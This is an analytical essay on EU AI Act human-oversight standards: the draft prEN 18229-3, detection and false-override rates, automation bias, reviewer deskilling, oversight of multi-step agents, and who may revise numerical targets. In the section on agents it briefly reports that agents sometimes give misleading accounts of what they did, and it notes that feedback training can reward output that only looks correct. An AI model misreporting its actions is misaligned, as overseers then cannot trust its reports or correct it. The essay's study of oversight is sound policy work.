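A standard could avoid this by fixing how to measure the detection rate and requiring the provider to declare the result, as Article 15 does for accuracy. The provider would set its own target based on its risk assessment and measure performance with a test that an inspector could repeat. A bank choosing between two credit tools could then compare their declared rates, which it can't do if each supplier invents its own test. Because the standard has to cover every sector, agreeing on a method seems a better use of a committee's time than negotiating a single percentage.

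### The draft on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026 ("pr" marks a draft). It became a separate document in stages. In December 2025, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) still placed the subject in Part 1 of the series, together with logging and transparency. By March 2026, the Serbian standards institute listed a Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight", and by August the title no longer mentioned transparency.

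The German enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN. No result was public by early December. According to the British Standards Institution's enquiry page, the draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. It is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it isn't specific to any sector.

According to DIN's contents list, the draft groups oversight measures by when the person acts: after the output (retrospective review), when the system raises a warning (alert-triggered intervention), or throughout (continuous monitoring). Several subclauses cover matters that require a number, which either the committee or the provider would have to set.

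| Subclause | Number the subject calls for |
|---|---|
| 5.2.2 Reaction timeframe | Time left to act before harm occurs |
| 5.2.4 Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Reaction time too short for a person |
| 5.2.5 Overload and conflict | Most cases or alerts one overseer can handle |
| 5.3.2 Retrospective review measures | Share of outputs reviewed, and how soon |
| 5.3.3 Alert-triggered intervention measures | Share of wrong outputs that trigger an alert |
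| 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring measures | Longest time one person can keep watch |
| 5.4.2 Limitations on residual risk | Most risk the provider may leave to the deployer |
| 5.5.2 Testing for automation bias | Share of wrong outputs that test users accept |
| 5.7.5 Safe state transition | Time until the system is in a safe state |

None of the headings includes a figure. Because the draft covers every sector, the provider would probably have to set most of these values itself. For example, if a credit tool sends refusals an hour after scoring, a person has an hour to react, but a safety component in an electricity grid may have to act within a fraction of a second. No single time limit would suit both. The standard could instead require the provider to state the time available and show that overseers can act within it.

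The grid component also illustrates the subclause on infeasibility. If nobody can react in time, the override has to happen beforehand, through limits on what the system may do, or afterwards, through review. A threshold based on measured human reaction times would make it harder for a provider to declare real-time oversight infeasible when it is merely expensive.

For alert-triggered oversight, the most important number is the share of wrong outputs for which the software raises an alert. Suppose that share is 80% and officers correct 90% of the errors they are alerted to. The detection rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If the bank needs 87%, training officers won't be enough, because even perfect officers would correct only the 80% they are alerted to. Lowering the alert threshold would flag more errors, but also more correct outputs, which can overload officers. An officer who needs six minutes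 per alert can handle ten an hour, and with more than that will have to rush or leave some unread.

Retrospective review needs a sample size and a time limit. If 1% of results are wrong, a reviewer must re-examine 299 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A bank that reviews refusals within a week may still be able to offer the loan, but a review a week later would not help someone the police had wrongly stopped.

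Subclause 5.4.2 could affect the division of responsibility most. It belongs to a group on measures the deployer carries out, and its heading suggests a limit on how much risk the provider may leave to those measures. Under such a limit, the provider of a tool that gets 8% of its scores wrong couldn't simply instruct banks to review more carefully.

The draft has one subclause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, so it evidently requires more than a warning in the manual. But the testing subclause takes up less than a page, because it starts on the same page as four other headings, including the next subclause, on interpreting outputs. That leaves little room to specify the choice of cases, the sample size and the scoring. The only annex maps the standard to the Act. The draft may refer to test methods published elsewhere, but the layout suggests that it requires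 testing without specifying a test or a pass mark.

The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. A loan officer disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides it by entering a different one, and reverses it by undoing a refusal that has already taken effect. These are mostly pass-or-fail conditions, but reversal also needs a time limit, because undoing a refusal does little for a mortgage applicant who has already lost the house to another buyer.

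### International guidance on the same subject

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105. According to ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024), it applies to all types of organisation and to the whole life of an AI system. It therefore covers banks and hospitals that use AI, whereas the European draft is written mainly for providers. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a later draft, open for comment until 16 February 2026.

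The document is guidance, as its title indicates, so an assessor can't fail a provider for ignoring its recommendations. Even if it recommended a detection rate, that figure would create no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless a European standard incorporated it and the Commission cited the standard. The guidance may be more influential outside the EU. Langer and colleagues note that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce requirements for human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though these are less specific than the EU's.

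European bodies prefer to build on international standards, but the Commission has already judged one of them, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duty because its concept of risk and overall objective were too different from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42105 could face the same objection if it treats oversight mainly as a way to protect the organisation that uses the system, though a deployer could still use parts of it.

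### Progress by December 2026

So far, the Commission has cited one standard for the AI Act's high-risk rules, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. The others are still in development.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for setting up, running and maintaining a provider's quality management system. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard addresses measures on human oversight. EN 18286 is a process standard, so a provider can use it to show that it has a procedure for designing oversight, but not that overseers catch anything. The standard's citation suggests that the Commission applies its checklist flexibly, since a quality management system belongs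 to a company rather than a product.

The drafts have taken far longer than planned. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope, and how they fitted together. The committee later adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, but some steps were still slow. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), the draft on risk management was finished in December 2025 and went to the Commission before its public enquiry. The draft on logging, now alone in Part 1, didn't go to enquiry until 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date that iTeh Standards records.

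For the oversight standard to be useful from the start, the Commission has to cite it before the rules for credit and hiring tools apply on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to citation. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the oversight standard by the end of August 2027, less than 11 months after the German enquiry closed. That is achievable, but it leaves little time for a second enquiry or for developing and validating a test with human overseers, and the easiest way to meet the deadline would be to leave out numerical targets.

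### Deployers and uses the standard cannot foresee

Harmonised standards are not binding by themselves, but they may be hard to avoid in practice. A hospital or public office can require its suppliers to follow one, and an auditor will want to know why a provider chose not to.

Harmonised standards also cover providers much better than deployers. The European Commission describes its request as covering Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, a list that omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. A bank therefore can't gain a presumption that its loan officers are competent or have enough time by following a standard. The checklist is a further obstacle to setting a minimum number of staff, because that would be a requirement on a company's resources.

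A figure could still bind deployers through the provider's instructions, which they have to follow. If the standard requires providers to state the review time behind their detection rate, and a provider specifies ten minutes per file, the bank has to allow that time, even though the standard was voluntary for the provider. The draft's subclauses on measures that deployers carry out could work this way. The bank would then have a strong interest in how realistic the provider's trial was.

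No standards committee can anticipate every use of a system. It might write a standard for a tool that ranks job applicants without considering that an employer could use the tool to rank staff for redundancy. The people affected, the likely errors and the time available for correction are all different in that case. A provider that follows the standard still has to assess the risks of its own system.

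### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical requirements itself, in an implementing act called a common specification. It may do so only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that don't comply with the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable time.

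The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, which arguably already gives the Commission grounds to adopt common specifications. But as a draft nears publication, it gets harder to claim that no standard is on the way. In February 2026, the European Commission said it wasn't planning common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Guidance would be quicker but wouldn't give providers a presumption of conformity.

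A detection rate in a common specification would be harder to depart from than the same rate in a harmonised standard. Following either creates a presumption of conformity, but a provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the specification set a rate of 85%, a provider that achieved 80% would have to argue that it had reached the same protection in some other way, perhaps with a tool that makes fewer errors.

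### Who should choose the number

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, objects to how the standards are written. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The group argues that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that those for AI will affect fundamental rights, and that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It wants the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public. The objection is especially strong for target levels, because a detection rate for a credit tool implicitly sets how many people may wrongly be refused a loan.

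Price is part of the complaint about access, since DIN sells the oversight draft from €105.20. The barrier is lower at least during an enquiry, because the British page has a button for reading the draft and commenting on it. That page showed four comments. The Commission also has to disclose a standard once it has cited it, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to cited standards. But by then, readers can no longer influence the text.

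Anjinho (2025), the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the group's complaint in September 2025. In its reply, the European Commission defended the system mainly by pointing to its own checks before, during and after drafting, and to the right of Parliament and member states to object. It also argued that industry needs a central role because companies have the technical expertise and are the main users of the standards. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

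The Commission's evidence on the balance of interests is a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is hard to verify from outside because the Commission holds no official statistics, the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. There is firmer evidence that other interests take part. An organisation for small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. EU funding averages €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC across all their standards work, though the Commission accepts that the cost and length of the process still make it harder for such groups to participate.

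In a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission keeps the standards bodies accountable and reviews their work meaningfully (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, and put that request in the title of the announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

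This clears the Commission of handling the process badly, but it doesn't establish that a standards committee should decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. The Commission's review is a weaker safeguard on that question than on others. The Commission can reject a standard that falls short of the law, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a legally sound one. Where the law sets no level, it would be hard to show that a target of 85% is wrong and 90% is right.

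Governments were more open when they agreed that a driver should have ten seconds to take over from an automated car. Anyone can read the Dutch delegate's objection to the evidence for an earlier figure, whereas JTC 21's minutes are not public. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes or lists of participants. If the committee chose 85%, a refused applicant might be able to read the figure but not the reasons for it.

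The committee is well placed to decide how to run a seeded test, how many cases it needs and how to report the result. It would be better for a body that answers to the public to decide how many wrongful refusals are tolerable. The Commission could set that number in a common specification if the conditions for writing one were met. If the committee does include a level, it should at least publish its reasoning and evidence so that outsiders can challenge the figure.

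## Why a fixed target goes out of date

Suppose a committee does agree on a target, or a bank justifies its own, such as the 87% detection rate that keeps a credit tool's wrong results at 1%. That target is right for a tool that gets 4% of its scores wrong and for officers who wrongly change 0.5% of the correct ones. It also depends on the officers' skills and workload when the bank tested them. All of this can change within a few years, but the target stays at 87% until someone revises it.

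### A tool that makes fewer mistakes

Suppose each new version of the tool makes fewer errors, while the officers still catch 87% of them and wrongly change 0.5% of the correct scores. The table shows the results for 10,000 applicants.

| Tool's error share | Wrong scores before review | Errors corrected | Right scores spoiled | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 348 | 48 | 100 |
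| 2% | 200 | 174 | 49 | 75 |
| 1% | 100 | 87 | 50 | 63 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 44 | 50 | 56 |

In the last row the officers still meet their target, but the final error share is 0.56%, and applicants would have been slightly better off with no review. More than half of the overrides are mistakes. Review stops helping when the tool's error share falls to about 0.57%. If the tool's errors halved every year, its error share would fall from 4% to that level in under three years.

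The 87% target also prevents the obvious fix of having officers demand stronger evidence before they override a score. Officers who are just as good at telling right scores from wrong ones, using the best threshold for the new tool, would catch only 66% of its errors but wrongly override 0.05% of the right scores. They would fail the target even though they would leave only 0.22% of results wrong, less than half the tool's own error share.

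Officers may not become more cautious on their own. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people override reliable systems because they want to contribute, underestimate the system and trust human judgement more. It predicts that, as AI advances, these systems will fall further short of what they could achieve when a human reviews their output. The article offers no measurements over time to support this, but the table shows how it could happen, since the officers' own mistakes stay constant while the errors they could correct disappear.

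### Errors too rare to notice

A better tool also changes how people look for errors by making errors rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when targets were present in 50% of trials, and 30% when targets were present in 1% of trials.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons of searches for rare and more common targets, from 29 publications, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The shift was not reliably smaller for professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices.

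People therefore tend to behave roughly like the cautious officers above, and a falling detection rate does not always mean worse work. But if a missed error is far worse than a false override, as with a bomb in a suitcase, the same shift does harm, and the target should stay high even though it gets harder to meet.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to credit review. They tested visual search, and few had targets in fewer than 1% of trials. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Loan officers seldom find out, so they may shift less. Reviewers of face matches often find out within minutes, and in one face-matching experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks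 do the opposite and broaden what they count as a target. A loan officer who almost never sees a real error could start treating harmless oddities as errors, which would raise the false-override rate.

Seeding also distorts the queue more when real errors are rare. With the improved tool, 246 planted errors would raise the share of wrong files from 0.5% to 2.9%, so officers would probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than in normal work.

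A bank could avoid this distortion by planting errors permanently, which may also help officers find the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of trials. Adding trials with known targets helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one. Officers who practise on misread payslips may therefore get no better at noticing that the tool ignored a document. A second reader may work equally well, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

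### Skills that fade with use

Some targets use human performance as their reference point, such as that of an unaided officer or an experienced underwriter. If years of using the tool wear down these people's skills, the reference point moves.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the same doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no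 clear improvement on their unaided rate before AI was introduced.

The fall could have other causes. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so this indicator is not a detection rate, and a change in the patients would change it too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but accept that an observational study can't rule out such explanations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

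A later study did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and 30.0% after it was taken away. The rate did not change significantly for either the experienced or the inexperienced doctors. However, some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and the inexperienced group had well over a year to improve through ordinary practice, which may have masked a loss.

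The two studies may both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would do little to help a bank that uses its tool every day, because its officers, like the Polish doctors, are still using AI.

A small loss of skill can lower a target considerably. Suppose a bank requires officers using an AI tool to do at least as well as they would unaided, when they get 3% of cases wrong. With the original tool, they must catch 37% of its errors to meet that standard. If their unaided error rate rises to 3.5% and the bank recalculates, the target drops to about 25%, which weakens the safeguard for applicants.

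### More cases than people can review

A detection rate applies only to the workload at which it was measured. Reviewing 10,000 files at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one officer. If the tool lets the bank handle 50,000 files with the same officer, each file gets two minutes, and a rate measured at ten minutes no longer applies.

The officer could instead keep to ten minutes and review a fifth of the files. That would catch 87% of the errors in those files but only about 17% of all errors. A bank that counts only the reviewed files could still report 87%, so the target has to cover every output, including unreviewed ones.

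As the number of applicants grows, the same tolerated error share also allows more wrong results. A limit of 1% allows 100 people to get a wrong result among 10,000 applicants, and 500 among 50,000. If the bank originally justified the limit as 100 people a year, its officers' false overrides would now exceed that number on their own, affecting 240 people.

A bank can review fewer files if the tool flags the doubtful ones, but the amount of review needed is hard to predict from the tool's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and the other 39.2%. A bank that switched from the first to the second would have to review about a third more files.

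The problem is worst when a system constantly asks for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. This position paper draws on other people's research and gives no rate at which attention fails, so a bank would have to find that limit for its own officers.

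### Agents that take many steps

So far the credit tool has produced one score per applicant, which made it clear what counted as an output. An AI agent instead carries out a series of steps towards a goal. A credit agent might fetch the applicant's record, read the payslips, email the employer, decide which documents to trust and send the refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. A target of "87% of wrong outputs" doesn't specify which of these to count.

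Whether errors are counted per step or per case makes a large difference. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per case, each step independently has a 0.5% chance of going wrong, and one wrong step spoils the case. The error share is then 0.5% per step but 4.9% per case. An overseer who catches 87% of the wrong steps but wrongly changes 0.5% of the right ones raises the share of spoiled cases to 5.5%.

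In practice the steps are not independent, because one error can lead to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists ways this happens, such as an agent storing a wrong value and reusing it. For example, a misread income leads to a wrong affordability calculation and then to a wrong refusal. An overseer who corrects the income immediately has caught one error out of one, while an overseer who misses it and corrects the other two has caught two out of three, possibly after the agent has sent the wrong figure to someone else.

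For agents, a bank could count finished cases in which the applicant got the right result. It could also measure the share of wrong actions that overseers stop before they take effect, at least for actions that are hard to undo, such as reporting a default to a credit register. The bank cannot calculate either figure from the old detection rate, so it would have to start a new data series.

Overseers can probably still follow many of today's agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Longer runs encourage overseers to take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible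 when several agents interact. If so, a target would have to apply to limits set in advance or to later review.

### Systems that outperform their overseers

In some tasks, the system is already better than the expert who checks it. In-Mind cites a study of lung cancer scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI about 80%. A less accurate expert can still be a useful overseer, but only by identifying the cases the system gets wrong.

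People can be bad at judging when to intervene. In the experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an algorithm's estimates of how well other people had performed. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but 60% of those with the largest errors, and they adjusted the latter by less. Other overseers may stop intervening altogether. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that operators who feel unqualified may defer to a system's apparent expertise.

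Training can make errors harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, and that the remaining errors may not resemble the mistakes reviewers are used to. This is a prediction about AI-generated safety research, not a measurement. It applies less to a credit score from a model trained on repayment records than to a language model's written explanation of that score.

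The test also becomes unreliable, because it depends on someone knowing the right answers. Suppose expert underwriters make the wrong yes-or-no decision in 1% of cases and the tool does so in 0.5%, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 1.5% of cases, and the tool will be right in two-thirds of those. If the bank treats every disagreement as an error by the tool, it will reward officers for overturning correct decisions.

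Planted input errors, such as a wrong income figure, avoid this problem because an officer can catch them without judging credit better than the tool does. Targets for catching these errors should therefore last longer than targets for overall judgement, although they cover only the kinds of error that people can check.

### Keeping a target current

The easiest way to update a target is to set it at whatever overseers currently achieve. The table shows why this is risky. Two banks start from the position in the first column, and both lower their target from 87% to 66%.

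| | Starting point | Better tool, more cautious officers | Same tool, weaker officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's error share *e* | 4% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Detection rate *d* | 87% | 66% | 66% |
| False-override rate *f* | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Final error share | 1.0% | 0.22% | 1.8% |

The first bank serves its applicants much better than before, while the second has let its reviewing get worse and adjusted the target to match. Holding both to 87% would expose the second bank's decline but push the first towards needless overrides.

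It makes more sense to fix the purpose and recalculate the number. The purpose could be that no more than 1% of results are wrong and that review at least halves the number of errors the tool makes alone. The second condition matters because the better tool would meet the first without review. To halve that tool's errors, officers would have to catch 60% of them if they wrongly changed 0.05% of its correct scores. If they wrongly changed 0.5%, no detection rate would be high enough. The choice of halving has to be justified, but the condition doesn't get easier to meet when officers lose skill.

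Recalculating the target gives the bank and the provider a reason to understate the tool's errors. If they report an error share of 2% when it is really 4%, the required detection rate under the 1% limit falls from 87% to 75%, and about 1.5% of results are wrong. Someone with no stake in the answer should therefore measure the error share or at least check it.

Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system already needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Turning a scoring tool into an agent would probably qualify. A planned update that cuts the error share from 4% to 0.5% might not, even though it makes the old target harmful. Fading skills and a fivefold workload would not qualify, because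 neither changes the system. A bank therefore also needs its own triggers for a new test, such as a new version of any kind, a large rise in cases per officer or a change in how the tool flags doubtful files.

An expiry date covers slow changes that set off none of these triggers. If the tool's errors halve every year, a two-year limit would force a recalculation before the 87% target starts to do harm. But the replacement could well be late, as the Act's standards have been. Expiry should therefore leave the duty of oversight in place and remove only the provider's right to rely on the old target. Until a new target exists, the provider would have to show with a new test that its oversight works.

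To recognise fading skills, a bank needs a fixed comparison. It could give the same cases to the same panel every year, including some underwriters who regularly work without the tool. If the ordinary officers fall behind that group, the tool may be eroding their skills. If both groups decline on new cases but not on old ones, the errors have probably become harder. Repeating the same cases with the same people also requires fewer seeded errors, because differences between people and between cases no longer affect the comparison. With new people and new cases each time, a bank would need about 580 seeded errors per round for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 87% to 81%.

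Panels also go out of date. Members remember cases and retire, and the bank may learn little about the 2029 version of the system from errors typical of the 2026 version. The bank could replace a quarter of the cases each year and have the panel judge both the outgoing and the incoming ones to see how much harder or easier the new set is.

The same overlap would help whenever the target changes. For at least one period, the bank should publish its results under both the old and the new method, along with the tool's error share, the false-override rate and the final error share. When the unit changes from outputs to whole cases, this overlap is the only link between the two series. A regulator might hesitate to publish a cut in the target from 87% to 66%, because it looks like a retreat even when it helps applicants. If the final error share were printed next to it, readers could see whether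 wrong results had fallen to 0.22% or risen to 1.8%.

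## Who may change the targets, and when

As a credit tool improves, its target may have to fall from 87% to 66%, and someone needs the authority to change it. A bank can revise its own figure as soon as it has run a new test. Once a figure has official force, who can change it depends on the kind of text that contains it. The table lists these texts by how much political agreement is needed to change them, from most to least.

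| Text | Who acts | Who can block it | Time needed | Could it carry a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act itself | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council adopt | Parliament or Council | Eight months for the 2026 amendment, over three years for the original | Yes |
| Delegated act | Commission | Parliament or Council | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Not in Article 14, but possibly for machinery |
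| Common specification | Commission | Committee of member states | No fixed period | Yes, though providers may justify an equivalent |
| Guidelines | Commission | Nobody, formally | No fixed period | Yes, as advice |
| Revised standard | CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies, or the Commission by not citing it | Often years | Yes, with a presumption of conformity |

A standard is the easiest route politically because it needs no vote in Parliament, but it isn't always the fastest. Work on the first oversight standard has already taken several times as long as the 2026 amendment.

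### What the Commission may change by delegated act

A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under a power that Parliament and the Council have delegated to it. It can change only the non-essential elements of a law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) contains the current wording of Article 97, which lists the provisions of the AI Act that grant such a power. Articles 14 and 26 are not on the list, so the Commission can't use a delegated act to add a detection rate to Article 14 or delete the word "effectively" from it. Either change would require Parliament and the Council to pass a new law.

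Article 7 lets the Commission change the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and so where the oversight duties apply, but not how much oversight those duties require. The Commission may add or modify a use if it belongs to one of the annex's eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It may remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided that the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the annex, mentions tenant screening, motor insurance and debt collection among the uses that people wanted the list to cover. If the Commission added tenant screening, letting agencies would need overseers under the same duty as banks, which sets no measurable level of oversight.

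Article 7's criteria include whether a person can override a decision that might cause harm, so measured oversight could affect which uses Annex III lists. Suppose lenders showed that their officers catch 99% of errors and asked the Commission to remove credit scoring from the list. Granting the request would remove the duty that keeps those officers in place, so a high detection rate is a poor reason to grant it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, for uses already on the list, human involvement does not change a system's classification.

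Article 11(3) gives the Commission a less obvious power that may be more useful for target levels. The Commission can amend Annex IV, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, to keep pace with technical progress. Annex IV already requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. A delegated act could require that assessment to include the detection rate and false-override rate from a trial. This wouldn't set a level, but it would give inspectors comparable figures for every credit tool. The Commission would have to argue that inspectors need the figures to assess compliance, and anyone who thinks Article 14 requires only a usable override button would dispute that.

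Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either wants more time. Either can also revoke the power to adopt such acts at any time. Most of these powers run until August 2029 and then renew for another five years, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire.

### Products with their own safety laws

The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write the oversight requirements for it in delegated acts under the machinery regulation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and the amendment does not rule out numerical targets. For a robot arm whose AI detects people nearby, the Commission could set a maximum time to reach a safe state. Parliament and the Council would have two months to object, or four with an extension.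 The Commission must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules for aviation.

A new provision, Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit how far specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to products that stayed in the main regime, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Commission may do this only if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well as the requirement and the limitation does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. It must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. If Parliament or the Council uses the full six months to consider them, they will take effect only in February 2028, half a year before the rules for these products start to apply. Credit and hiring tools are outside this power because they are high-risk under Annex III.

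Suppose the Commission considers exempting the maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump from part of Article 14 because medical device law already requires the pump to be safe to use. It must first establish that medical device law gives protection "equivalent or higher" than Article 14 does, so it has to compare levels of protection. The Commission can compare two rules about stop buttons by reading them, but it would need trial results to compare how well two regimes help a doctor notice a wrong dose. If users caught 70% of dosing errors with devices approved under medical device law alone, and 90% with devices that also met Article 14, the protection would not be equivalent. Any delegated act granting such an exemption must also specify its conditions, which could include a minimum result in a user trial.

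The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in this way, but not Article 26. A hospital would therefore still have to assign competent overseers to a pump whose maker no longer had to follow all of Article 14. But the Commission may limit Article 13, which requires the provider to supply instructions for use. If medical device law demanded less detail in those instructions, the hospital could lose some of the information it needs to fulfil its duty. The condition on overall protection should prevent that if the Commission looks at both articles together.

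### Common specifications and revised standards

Once the conditions for a common specification are met, the Commission can adopt one without Parliament. It drafts the text, which a committee of member states' representatives can block by qualified majority. This is probably the quickest way to give a detection rate legal weight across the EU, but the figure might not last, because Article 41 obliges the Commission to repeal the overlapping part of the specification when it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement. A specified rate of 85% could therefore be replaced by a standard that requires a test but sets no pass mark.

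Revising a standard repeats much of the original procedure, including the public enquiry and the Commission's assessment. European standards are reviewed at least every five years, so a standard adopted in August 2027 might not be reviewed until 2032. The committee can start earlier, but a new figure affects the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has cited the new version. Until the Commission withdraws the old reference, a provider can keep relying on the old figure.

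The 2026 amendment may lead to standards better suited to numerical targets. It requires the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, that help companies comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. The current oversight draft has to work for every sector, whereas a committee writing only for lifts could agree on a single time limit.

### Guidelines and monitoring plans

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and the 2026 amendment added Article 26 to that list. The addition helps because the harmonised standards don't cover deployers' duties. The guidelines could use an example, such as a bank whose tool gets 4% of scores wrong, to show which detection rate keeps wrong results at 1%. The Commission must involve the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit, but the Board has no veto.

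Guidelines don't bind anyone. As datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A recommended figure would still matter. Member states must take the guidelines into account in their rules on penalties, and a bank whose officers performed far below that figure would need a good explanation.

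No draft of the guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 covers only classification, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidelines on the obligations themselves will follow. The Act sets no deadline for those. A deadline might not have helped much, since the May draft came out more than three months after the classification guidelines were due on 2 February. Work on Article 27 is further along. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on the questionnaire that banks and public bodies will use, and the Commission could still add a field for the expected detection rate.

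Post-market monitoring could supply the data for revising a target. Under Article 72, a provider must collect information, partly from deployers, on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. By 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, the Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template. The template could include fields for the tool's error share, the detection and false-override rates from seeded tests, and the number of files per officer. With those figures, a provider could recalculate the target for each new version and notice if officers' skills were fading.

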